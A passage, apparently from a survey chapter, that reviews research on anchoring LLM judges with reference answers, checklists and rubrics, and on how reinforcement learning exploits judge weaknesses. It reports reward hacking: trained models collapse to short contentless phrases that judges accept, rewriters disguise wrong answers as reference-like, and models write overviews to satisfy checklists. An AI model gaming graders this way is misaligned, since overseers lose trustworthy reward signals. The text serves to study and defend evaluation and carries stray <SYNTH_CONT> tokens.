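Without a reference, two judges can differ because each applies a different standard of quality. Jeong encountered this problem with biomedical questions that have no reference answers because nobody has answered them yet. Judges first scored answers on a few abstract qualities using a continuous scale, and the Spearman correlation between judges was only 0.35.

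Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight checklist items for each question and fixed them before grading began. One question asks whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist says an answer must name a specific mechanism, state that no such treatment has entered trials for the disease, and not claim that one works. The judge marks each item as met, partly met or not met, and each item has a weight from 1 to 3. With these checklists, the correlation between judges rose to 0.82.

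The rise is large, but the comparison can't separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. Concrete items replaced abstract qualities, and fixed criteria replaced each judge's own reading. Jeong credits the fixed criteria, but testing that would require a third group of judges, each writing its own checklist for the same question. The paper also gives no sample size for the two correlations and leaves comparison with human experts to later work.

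Agreement was more modest in a further check in the same paper, in which two judges from different developers graded 2,498 answers with the frozen checklists. Jeong counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the points, and the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.65. Changing the judge moved no model's success rate by more than 4.1 percentage points, and the leading models stayed in the same order. Checklist grading is therefore more consistent for ranking models than for judging individual answers, which matters for optimization because an optimizer works on individual answers.

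Sharing a checklist raises agreement between judges whether or not the checklist is good. In the Moon example, careful judges should all give the fluent wrong answer 0.4, because the items leave little room for disagreement. Their agreement doesn't show that an answer with the wrong cause deserves 0.4, since the choice of items and weights already settled that. A frozen checklist moves disagreement from grading answers to writing the checklist, and a correlation between judges doesn't measure disagreement there.

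### Checklists compared with human ratings

Studies with human ratings give a less impressive result for checklists. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods from 2024. CheckEval split qualities such as a summary's fluency into handwritten yes-or-no questions and used the share of yes answers as the score. TICK had a language model write the checklist and reported better correlation with human ratings.

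Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether such gains hold for all judges and all questions. GPT-4o wrote checklists following six sets of instructions, and eight models judged every answer ten times, both with and without a checklist. With a checklist, the judge marked each item as yes, no or not applicable before reaching its verdict. The team also tried a checklist only where the judge had been inconsistent without one.

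On 885 pairs of answers, checklists mostly helped. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, and using checklists selectively brought a significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. On 250 answers that judges rated one at a time from 1 to 5, selective use brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. Every judge rated these answers better with at least one type of checklist than with none, and worse with at least one other, but no type was best for every judge.

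Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the disappointing results. Three experts rated the 250 answers, and the reported correlation between them was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. Disagreement that large limits how closely any judge can match their average rating. The labels for the 885 pairs were far more reliable, with more than 90% agreement between annotators, and checklists showed a clearer benefit on those pairs.

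One type of checklist works partly like a reference because its items include the expected answer. For the derivative of $2x^2 + 5x$, an ordinary item has the judge check whether the response applies the power rule correctly, so the judge must be able to recognize a correct application. A more specific item has the judge check whether the response simplifies the derivative to $4x + 5$. The checklist with these specific items was the best option for GPT-4o on both tasks, though not for most of the other judges. By analogy with the finance questions, such items should help most where the judge can't solve the problem itself, and do the most harm where the included answer is wrong.

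The team also looked for items that made agreement worse. With Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, they took the checklists that had moved its scores away from the human ones and removed items one at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal brought the scores closer to the human ones, usually by a little. The researchers read 102 of these harmful items and found that more than 85% were consistent and usable. About three-quarters of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

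A sound checklist item can lower a judge's agreement with human raters. Suppose an instruction asks for a letter of about 250 words and an answer runs to 400. A judge using the checklist marks the failure, but a human rater who likes the letter may not count the words. Agreement then falls even though the judge is doing what the instruction requires. It can also fall because a small judge applies a sound item badly or gives it too much weight. An agreement score doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is a poor tool for deciding which items to keep.

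This also complicates the comparison with Jeong's result. Judges using a frozen checklist can correlate highly with each other and still agree little with people, and sometimes the judges will be right. The effect on training depends on who is wrong. If people overlook a word limit that the checklist enforces, training will produce letters of the right length, but if the judge misapplies the item, training will produce whatever the judge mistakes for compliance.

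### Scales with described levels

Scales without descriptions have well-documented problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges, including three trained specifically for judging, rate answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings changed from one run to the next and crowded near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this is because most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone. Crowding is a particular problem for training because small random or stylistic differences then decide which answer ranks first.

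Describing what the top level requires should spread the ratings out. Isolating this effect would require the same judges to rate the same answers on the same scale, with and without the description. Jeong's comparison comes close, but it replaced the scale with a checklist, so it shows that an undefined scale works badly without showing whether a defined one would have worked.

Described levels don't guarantee agreement with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that human raters had graded by level. The best judge it tested gave the exact level in 29.8% of cases, compared with 51.4% for human raters. At least one judge was right in fewer than 51.4% of cases, so picking the right judge each time would still not have matched the human raters.

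Exact matches are a strict standard for essay levels, since a judge that rates every essay one level too low scores zero even though it ranks them all correctly. The ranking matters more for an optimizer. But a judge that rates some kinds of essay too low and others too high would also get a low score, and training with it would drift towards the kinds it overrates.

Describing the tiers of a scale can lead judges to agree without settling how heavily to penalize a serious omission. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave an essay from the Thai bar exam 1, 7 and 8 points. The essay reached an acceptable conclusion but left out the legal provision that the case depended on, and the examiner who gave 1 point considered that omission decisive. Three language-model judges from different developers used a scale of described tiers and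 gave the essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6. All three noticed that it didn't cite the provision. One called the omission decisive but still placed the essay in a tier described as a correct final answer with acceptable reasoning.

The judges agreed because all three found a description that seemed to fit. The examiners disagreed about how heavily to penalize the omission, which the tier's description doesn't specify. The three human scores average 5.3, so the judges would look excellent if compared with the average, even though only the examiner who gave 7 was within a point of any judge's score. This essay is a striking case among the 15 that several examiners had graded, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

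### Errors that judges share

If judges made their mistakes independently, agreement between them would be good evidence of accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that references raised the average agreement between pairs of their 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, and interpret this as a sign that references give judges a shared basis for their judgments. Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors the judges share.

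When two judges disagree about which of two answers is better, exactly one of them is wrong. Let $a$ be the average accuracy and $g$ the share of pairs on which two judges agree. The share of pairs on which both are wrong is then

$$w = \frac{1 + g}{2} - a$$

Without a reference, $w$ is 0.883 − 0.737, or about 15% of pairs. With one, it is 0.907 − 0.791, or about 12%. References therefore reduced shared errors, but they also reduced each judge's errors overall, from 26% to 21%. When one judge was wrong, the chance that another was wrong too stayed at about 55%. If the judges' errors had been independent, that chance would have been only 26% without a reference and 21% with one. The averages from the individual judges differ slightly but lead to the same conclusion.

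Some of this overlap comes from pairs that are close calls and from human labels that are probably mistaken, where even good judges will seem to fail together. The rest consists of real errors that a second judge from the same set would not catch. References improved the judges but did not make their remaining mistakes more independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern with checklist items from HealthBench. On the 92 items where one judge model disagreed with the human labels, three language-model judges gave the same verdict as that model 55.8% of the time, twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three judges never beat the most accurate single judge on any of the datasets, and it trailed that judge by as much as 12.8 points on the essays. Combining judges removes errors they make separately, but these three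 shared many of their errors.

Judges can also agree with each other more than with people. In Jeong's test, two judges from different developers decided whether a cited article supported a claim, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.755. On a sample of 50 citations, a human reader who wasn't a medical expert agreed with one judge at 0.29 and with the other at 0.51. The reader rejected 6 citations, and the judges rejected 18 and 11. The judges may have been too strict, but Jeong points out that the reader may equally have accepted articles just because they were on the right topic. The high agreement between the judges doesn't show which explanation is right, and only an expert could settle it.

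### What ordinary answers leave out

An anchor can raise agreement by reducing a judge's noise, its bias, or both, and an agreement score doesn't show which. This matters because an optimizer can learn to exploit bias but not noise. Comparing judges with human raters doesn't fully solve this problem, because raters have their own preferences. For example, they slightly prefer formatted answers, as described earlier, so a judge with the same preference would agree with them more than a judge without it.

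A more basic limit is that an agreement study can only count mistakes on the answers it contains. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 includes a phrase that makes the judge award full marks whatever the rest says. The 1,385 pairs in Shi and colleagues' study would include about three such answers. Even if the judge got all three pairs wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points, far less than the study's margin of error of about 1.5 points.

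Selection makes the phrase much more common. If a developer keeps the best of 16 drafts, about 1.6% of the winners contain it. With 1,000 drafts, 63% do. Reinforcement learning can increase the share further. Under the ideal outcome described earlier, training multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If scores run from 0 to 1, and answers with the phrase get 1 while all others get 0.5, a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of an answer containing the phrase by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The share of answers with the phrase then rises from 0.1% to 13%. With half that penalty, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 96%.

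An anchor might well remove this weakness but introduce another, such as a rare form of surface matching that misleads the judge. Before optimization, neither weakness would visibly affect agreement, and two judges that shared either one would agree on the answers it led them to misjudge. To find such a weakness, a study has to examine answers that someone has deliberately changed or that an optimizer has selected.

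## Answers changed only on the surface

An experimenter can rewrite an answer so that only its form changes, which can expose weaknesses in the judge that ordinary answers don't reveal. The score should stay the same because the substance does, so any change shows how much form affects the score. In the Moon example, the experimenter could give the fluent wrong answer the reference's sentence order and vocabulary but leave the Earth's shadow as the cause.

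Measuring what the anchor contributes takes four figures: the judge's accuracy on the original answers and on the altered ones, each with and without the anchor. If $A$ is accuracy on the original answers and $A'$ is accuracy on the altered ones, the extra damage that the alteration does when the judge has the anchor is

$$D = (A_{\text{anchor}} - A'_{\text{anchor}}) - (A_{\text{none}} - A'_{\text{none}})$$

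The anchor makes the judge harder to mislead if $D$ is negative and easier to mislead if $D$ is positive. Experiments that give every judge an anchor can show that a weakness remains, but they can't measure $D$.

### Judges with a list of criteria

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that style dominated a judge's verdicts even when the judge was given a list of criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They told the judge to compare each pair on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as overall. Across the models in the test, the correlation between style scores and overall scores averaged 0.999 over four judges. The correlation with overall scores was 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

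A correlation like this doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts. A judge that already preferred one answer might have rated its style higher to match, and models that write well may also be better in other ways. The second experiment tested the effect of style more directly by altering the best-scoring model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and giving them an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

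These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one false fact in a long answer is a smaller change than a new tone in every sentence. Still, few people would mind a compressed answer more than a false one. The compression result also looks dated, since the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padding instead. Feuer and colleagues gave the judges criteria throughout the second experiment, so the results don't establish whether the criteria made style matter less.

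*Judging the Judges* makes that comparison. One of its prompts asked for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, followed by a verdict. The test included 200 pairs in which the worse answer had superficial appeal. Adding the criteria changed agreement with the human labels by two percentage points or less for four of the five judges. Agreement for the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 66.5% to 58.5%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

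The criteria didn't reliably reduce the preference for formatting either. The study measured this preference on pairs with the same content, as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. Reasoning step by step before the verdict lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt also included the five criteria and showed each pair in both orders, the figures were 0.73 and 0.74. The criteria may therefore have cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. No prompt reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge that had it.

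However, this is a weak test of anchors. Qualities like clarity apply to any answer, and a judge can easily count headings as clarity. The judge also chose its verdict separately from its criterion scores, so the verdict didn't have to match them. A checklist makes both problems less likely if its items are specific to the question and a program adds up the judge's verdicts on them.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides evidence about the effect of length when the anchor is more specific. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, most with an official answer, scoring criteria or both. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both wrote and graded answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but the average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. Within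 a single question, longer answers did score higher, which Lin attributes to their covering more of the criteria.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between two models, not between long and short versions of the same answer. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in substance, a preference for length could have offset that. Lin examined length only in gradings that used the anchor, so this result doesn't give $D$ either.

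### Weak answers restyled towards the anchor

An anchor also gives a rewriter something to imitate. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComplexEval, a test of how far such imitation misleads judges. Its basic part has 1,056 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, in 12 types of task such as coding, translation and open questions. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, wrote a reference for each question. A model also wrote weighted criteria, which a judge scores by degree rather than as yes-or-no items. For open questions, for example, factual accuracy has a weight of 45% and originality 5%.

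GPT-4o mini then rewrote the worse answer in each pair in two ways. The first version brought the answer closer to the reference by swapping a few terms, matching how the reference framed its points and borrowing a linking phrase. The second targeted the criteria by adding trivial facts, hedges and filler, but left the errors and omissions in place. Six judges scored every answer separately, and a gap of half a point or less counted as a tie. Three judges, QwQ 32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

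The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge gained or lost when it received the anchor:

| Judge | Reference, original answers | Reference, altered answers | Criteria, original answers | Criteria, altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +2.67 | −0.47 | −0.25 | −0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.74 | −1.66 | +0.54 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | +3.12 | −0.19 | +3.28 | −0.11 |
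| QwQ 32B | +4.00 | −1.15 | +1.68 | −2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.57 | −4.50 | +0.40 | −2.21 |
| o4-mini | +2.75 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.14 |

On the original answers, references raised accuracy by 0.57 to 4.74 points, and criteria changed it by −0.25 to +3.28 points. On the altered answers, references lowered accuracy by 0.19 to 4.50 points, and criteria lowered it by 0.11 to 2.21 points. Many of these losses are too small to mean much individually, and they aren't independent, because the judges all scored the same answers. But all 12 changes on the altered answers are losses, so the pattern is probably real.

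However, most of the drop in the judges' performance occurred even without the anchor. DeepSeek-V3 without a reference fell from 69.24% on the original pairs to 59.72% on the pairs restyled towards the reference, a drop of 9.52 points. With a reference, it fell from 73.98% to 58.06%, a drop of 15.92 points, which makes $D$ 6.40. Averaged over the six judges, the restyling lowered performance by about 8.3 points without a reference and 12.8 with one. The rewrites aimed at the criteria lowered it by 1.9 points without the criteria and 3.9 with them.

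A judge that never sees the reference can't be rewarding resemblance to it. It may have favored the polished style that the rewriter took from a stronger model's answer, or some rewrites may have improved the answers. For open questions, the rewriter was instructed to keep more than 70% of the factual content, which left room for real changes. A judge that correctly credited a real improvement would still have lost accuracy.

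When answers were restyled in this way, a reference lost all its benefit, and judges given one typically did about one point worse than judges without one. That matters if an optimizer learns to produce such answers, but the loss is less alarming than the title *Curse of Knowledge* suggests.

Li and colleagues first tried the alterations on 40 pairs from each type of task, then took most of the final set from the types where accuracy had changed most, so the average effect on an ordinary mix of tasks would probably be smaller. The rewriter was also a model explicitly instructed to exploit the anchor, so the results show that such answers are possible, but not how often an optimizer that receives only scores would produce them.

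### The five biases in ComplexEval

Li and colleagues name three biases that references can cause. Format bias is a preference for responses that share the reference's superficial features, such as its structure or key words. It would raise the score of the restyled wrong answer about the Moon. Solution fixation bias leads a judge to mark down valid alternatives to the reference's approach, such as the ball-and-lamp explanation. Stereotype amplification bias occurs when details in the reference or background material bring out stereotypes already present in the judge, which then favours behaviour that fits them.

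Criteria can cause two more biases. Criteria loophole bias leads a judge to overlook whatever the criteria leave out. For example, none of the four Moon items covers how long an orbit takes, so an answer could meet them all and still claim that the Moon circles the Earth once a year. Criteria entanglement bias is a halo effect in which a judge gives an answer similar marks on every criterion, even when it is much weaker on some.

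The advanced part of ComplexEval tests these biases on 400 harder responses: solutions to Olympiad maths problems, creative writing and role-play dialogues. In maths, an alteration succeeded if a judge that had located the error in the original solution no longer did so. In the other two areas, it succeeded if the score rose by a set amount. These are the success rates for creative writing:

| Judge | No alteration | Format | Solution fixation | Criteria loophole | Criteria entanglement |
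|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 12% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 19% | 45% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 20% | 44% | 15% | 22% |
| QwQ 32B | 19% | 28% | 52% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 22% | 53% | 18% | 34% |

The "no alteration" column is a baseline from unaltered responses, where apparent successes presumably come from scores that vary between runs. Solution fixation stands out, but this test changed more than the surface, because the rewriter added plot events from the reference story. In one example, an anonymous traveller who visits a design studio became a troubled woman with a blank journal, who overcomes her fears by writing. QwQ 32B's score rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues consider the new version cruder and less subtle, but another reader could prefer it.

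The maths test is cleaner because the rewriter had to keep every mistake at its original step. Copying the reference's style of reasoning made judges miss between 27% and 55% of the errors they had previously located, compared with a baseline of 8% to 27%. Even here, the rewriter used the reference's style to hide flawed solutions. The test included no sound solutions that used a different method, so it is still unclear how heavily a judge would penalize something like the ball-and-lamp explanation.

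The evidence for stereotype amplification is the weakest of the five. The team tested it only in role-play, where it exceeded the baseline by just 2 to 7 percentage points. The loophole results are more informative. In creative writing, the loophole rate was 8 to 12 points above the baseline for every judge. In role-play, judges deduct points for specific flaws, and these precise criteria evidently helped only some of them. The three general-purpose judges stayed within 2 points of the baseline, but the rate roughly doubled for the two reasoning judges, to 30% for QwQ 32B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

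Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable in general, but this may be true only of particular reasoning models. Their comparison of two DeepSeek models supports the conclusion: on the altered pairs, R1 lost an average of 3.4 points with anchors and V3 lost 1.3. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, lost only 0.6 points and was the most accurate judge on altered answers with either anchor.

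The team also tested how many criteria a judge can apply at once, using role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct flaws. A judge that checked all the criteria together never reported more than about 15 flaws. Checking one criterion at a time removed this ceiling, but the judge then found one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none. An optimizer could therefore exploit a long list graded in a single pass, since flaws beyond the ceiling would not be penalized.

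### Responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when they have the correct answer to compare against. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 30,000 questions with known answers, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the small model moved far from its starting point.

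The team then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its responses were only the same short phrase, which introduced reasoning that never followed. Most of the other responses were similar. The judge accepted about 90% of them as correct. A collapse this complete is easy to notice, unlike a gradual rise in credit for checklist items that the answers don't really meet.

To find out how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten contentless responses on five sets of questions, three in maths and two in general subjects. Each response was either blank, a punctuation mark or a generic phrase of the kind that introduces a worked solution. No response contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error, and nobody could argue that the alteration had improved the answer. The last column of this table shows how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers:

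| Judge | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Judge trained earlier from Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Retrained judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
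| Retrained judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted more than four times as many contentless responses. Results on agreement alone would have supported using Qwen2.5 72B, even though it ruined the training run. Acceptance rates also varied widely by type of question. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of contentless responses on one general set and 28.2% on a set of competition maths problems.

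The results show that a correct reference isn't enough to keep a judge from accepting an empty response. Every judge in this study had the reference, so we can't tell whether judges without one would have done better or worse. Newer judges may no longer accept the most obvious empty responses. In Lin's exam study, six judge configurations gave a blank answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings. But a blank sheet is only one of the ten kinds of response that Zhao and colleagues tried, and the generic phrases were often more effective at fooling judges.

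### Why it happens and what helps

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. The reference is correct, so a capable judge finds a match. This would explain why, within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more contentless responses than those with 7 and 14 billion. It doesn't explain why the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also accepted many, perhaps because they could recognize only a rough likeness.

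Removing the question from the prompt tests this explanation, because a judge that sees only the response and the reference has no problem to solve. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths. On one of the general sets it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best. The team recommends leaving out the question for maths, but for open-ended questions a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

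Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5 72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. If a judge tends to solve the question instead of reading the response, more reasoning may give it more opportunity to do so.

Training the judge was the most effective remedy. An earlier team had published 160,000 graded answers to questions with reference answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten contentless responses, which were not among the added examples, and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers.

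Most of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a judge. The original 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of contentless responses on average, while the judge that the earlier team trained from the same model on the 160,000 answers alone accepted only 1.1%. The added examples mainly lowered the highest acceptance rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The remedy also targets one kind of response, an opening sentence with nothing after it. The added examples don't teach a judge to reject a full-length wrong solution that resembles the reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that cues later in a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, could mislead judges too. They also tested the retrained judges only on fixed responses, with no optimizer searching for new ones.

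## Training with anchored and unanchored rewards compared

Researchers measure an anchor's effect during training by training copies of one model on the same prompts, changing only the reward, and comparing the results. *Chasing the Tail* mainly compared different versions of a checklist this way. Other teams have compared anchored rewards with holistic scores, learned reward models and checks of the final answer.

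### The same judge with and without a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, a rating from 1 to 10, in every run. Only the material it received alongside the answer changed:

| Anchor given to the judge | HealthBench score after training |
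|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Checklist written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points, as did giving it a checklist written without a reference. Turning the reference into a checklist added another 4. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%, so in this experiment good answers helped more when they were used for grading than when they were used as training examples.

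The physicians' checklists came from HealthBench itself, so they resemble the ones used in the test. They still did slightly worse than the best model-written checklists, which suggests that the trained model had not mainly learned what HealthBench's checklists tend to include. A stronger objection is that GPT-4o mini also graded the test, and that both the reward and the test favor answers that cover many points.

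In a larger run on about 20,000 medical prompts, the checklist reward beat the unanchored rating by up to a relative 31% and the reference-based rating by a small margin. The best version had the judge combine the items into a single rating. Adding up separate yes-or-no verdicts did somewhat worse, although style should have more influence on a single rating. Four generic items, such as being concise, did worse than items written for each prompt.

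The score was 37.2% with or without the absence items, and their wording may be part of the reason. One item, for a question about correcting acid in the blood, starts "Does not mention the risks". A judge told to reward answers that satisfy the items could easily reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on everyday requests. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of 130,000 instructions from real users. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the answers from 0 to 100, either overall or on each checklist item. Where a program could check an item, such as a required word, the team averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then trained the starting model on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences,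 using preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Further runs used preferences from two learned reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork. In the table, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well answers meet the requirements in an instruction. Arena-Hard (adjusted here for style) and AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) compare whole answers with another model's.

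| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

Training on the judge's checklist scores gave results 3.7 to 8.0 points higher than training on the same judge's holistic scores. Training without the checklist made the model worse than its starting point on three of the four tests. Programs account for some of the checklist's benefit, but the checklist run without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the run with no checklist.

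In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With checklist items about the language and accuracy of the translation, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

The paper's title overstates the result, though. Training with Skywork gave better results on both tests that compare whole answers, while the checklist did better on the two that count requirements met, so each reward did best on the tests most like it. Skywork also picked the preferred response in difficult chat pairs more often (89.9%, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores), but the model trained with it was worse at following requirements. Accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor predictor of training results.

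In early runs, the trained models also sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, a clear case of surface matching. This was presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. The team then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the response directly addressed the request without irrelevant material.

The way the team wrote the other checklist items also affected the results. Training with checklists based on the ways sample answers could fail gave a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists based on the instruction alone.

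### A model that judges itself with a reference

In both of those studies, the judge was a different model from the one being trained. Shi and colleagues had models judge their own answers, with reference answers as the main outside help. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 60,000 instructions and references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model.

Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared every pair, with or without the reference. Preference optimization used the best and worst of the five. For comparison, other runs took their preferences from ArmoRM or ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference.

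| Source of preferences after imitation | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Own judgment without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own judgment with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

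Averaged over the two models, the reference added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. Self-judging without a reference accounted for most of the improvement over imitation, adding 11.6 to 16.3 points. The margins of error on Arena-Hard are two to three points, so the 2.3-point gain for Qwen could be due to chance. The gains on AlpacaEval are well outside the margins there, which are less than one point.

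The reference substantially improved both models on coding and maths, but improved Qwen less on creative tasks. We would expect this if the judge used the reference mainly to check facts.

### Rewarding word overlap alone

In the ROUGE runs, the reward was surface matching and nothing else, yet both models improved on imitation. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this kind of reward more thoroughly. They used BLEU, an old measure of translation quality:

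$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the answer that also occur in the reference, $w_n$ is the weight given to sequences of that length, and $BP$ is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. The formula does not measure whether the answer is true.

The team trained three small models by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. They picked the prompts where the starting model's answers overlapped least with the references. Other runs used a learned reward model, random numbers or direct imitation of the references. GPT-4.1 mini graded the results on four tests of instruction following, which average as follows:

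| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU came close to training with the reward model for two of the three base models and trailed it by 2.4 points for the third. On the creative tasks in one of the tests, where a single reference should be most restrictive, the larger Qwen model scored nearly the same with BLEU (66.7) as with the reward model (67.2). In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better on two sets of questions, and there was no clear difference on a third.

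Such a crude reward probably didn't ruin the answers because the model never sees the reference while it writes. To share four-word sequences with a hidden text, it has to predict what a good answer would contain, and the correct facts are often its best guess. The rewriter in ComplexEval, by contrast, deliberately aimed for a reference-like answer. An optimizer that receives only scores can still learn habits common to many references, such as their usual length or headings, but it can't easily copy the details of each one.

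Training introduced at least one odd habit. After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so the models can't have picked up the habit by matching them. Models trained with the reward model came to use "Sure!" often in a similar way. Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had.

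The team trained with BLEU on each prompt only once and capped answers at 512 tokens, so a model trained for longer might still learn to raise its BLEU score without improving its answers. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on maths, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

### Right answers with faulty derivations

For maths problems, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, which serves as a very short reference. A confident tone can't affect the result, but the program doesn't check anything before the final answer. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) set out to show this limitation in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*.

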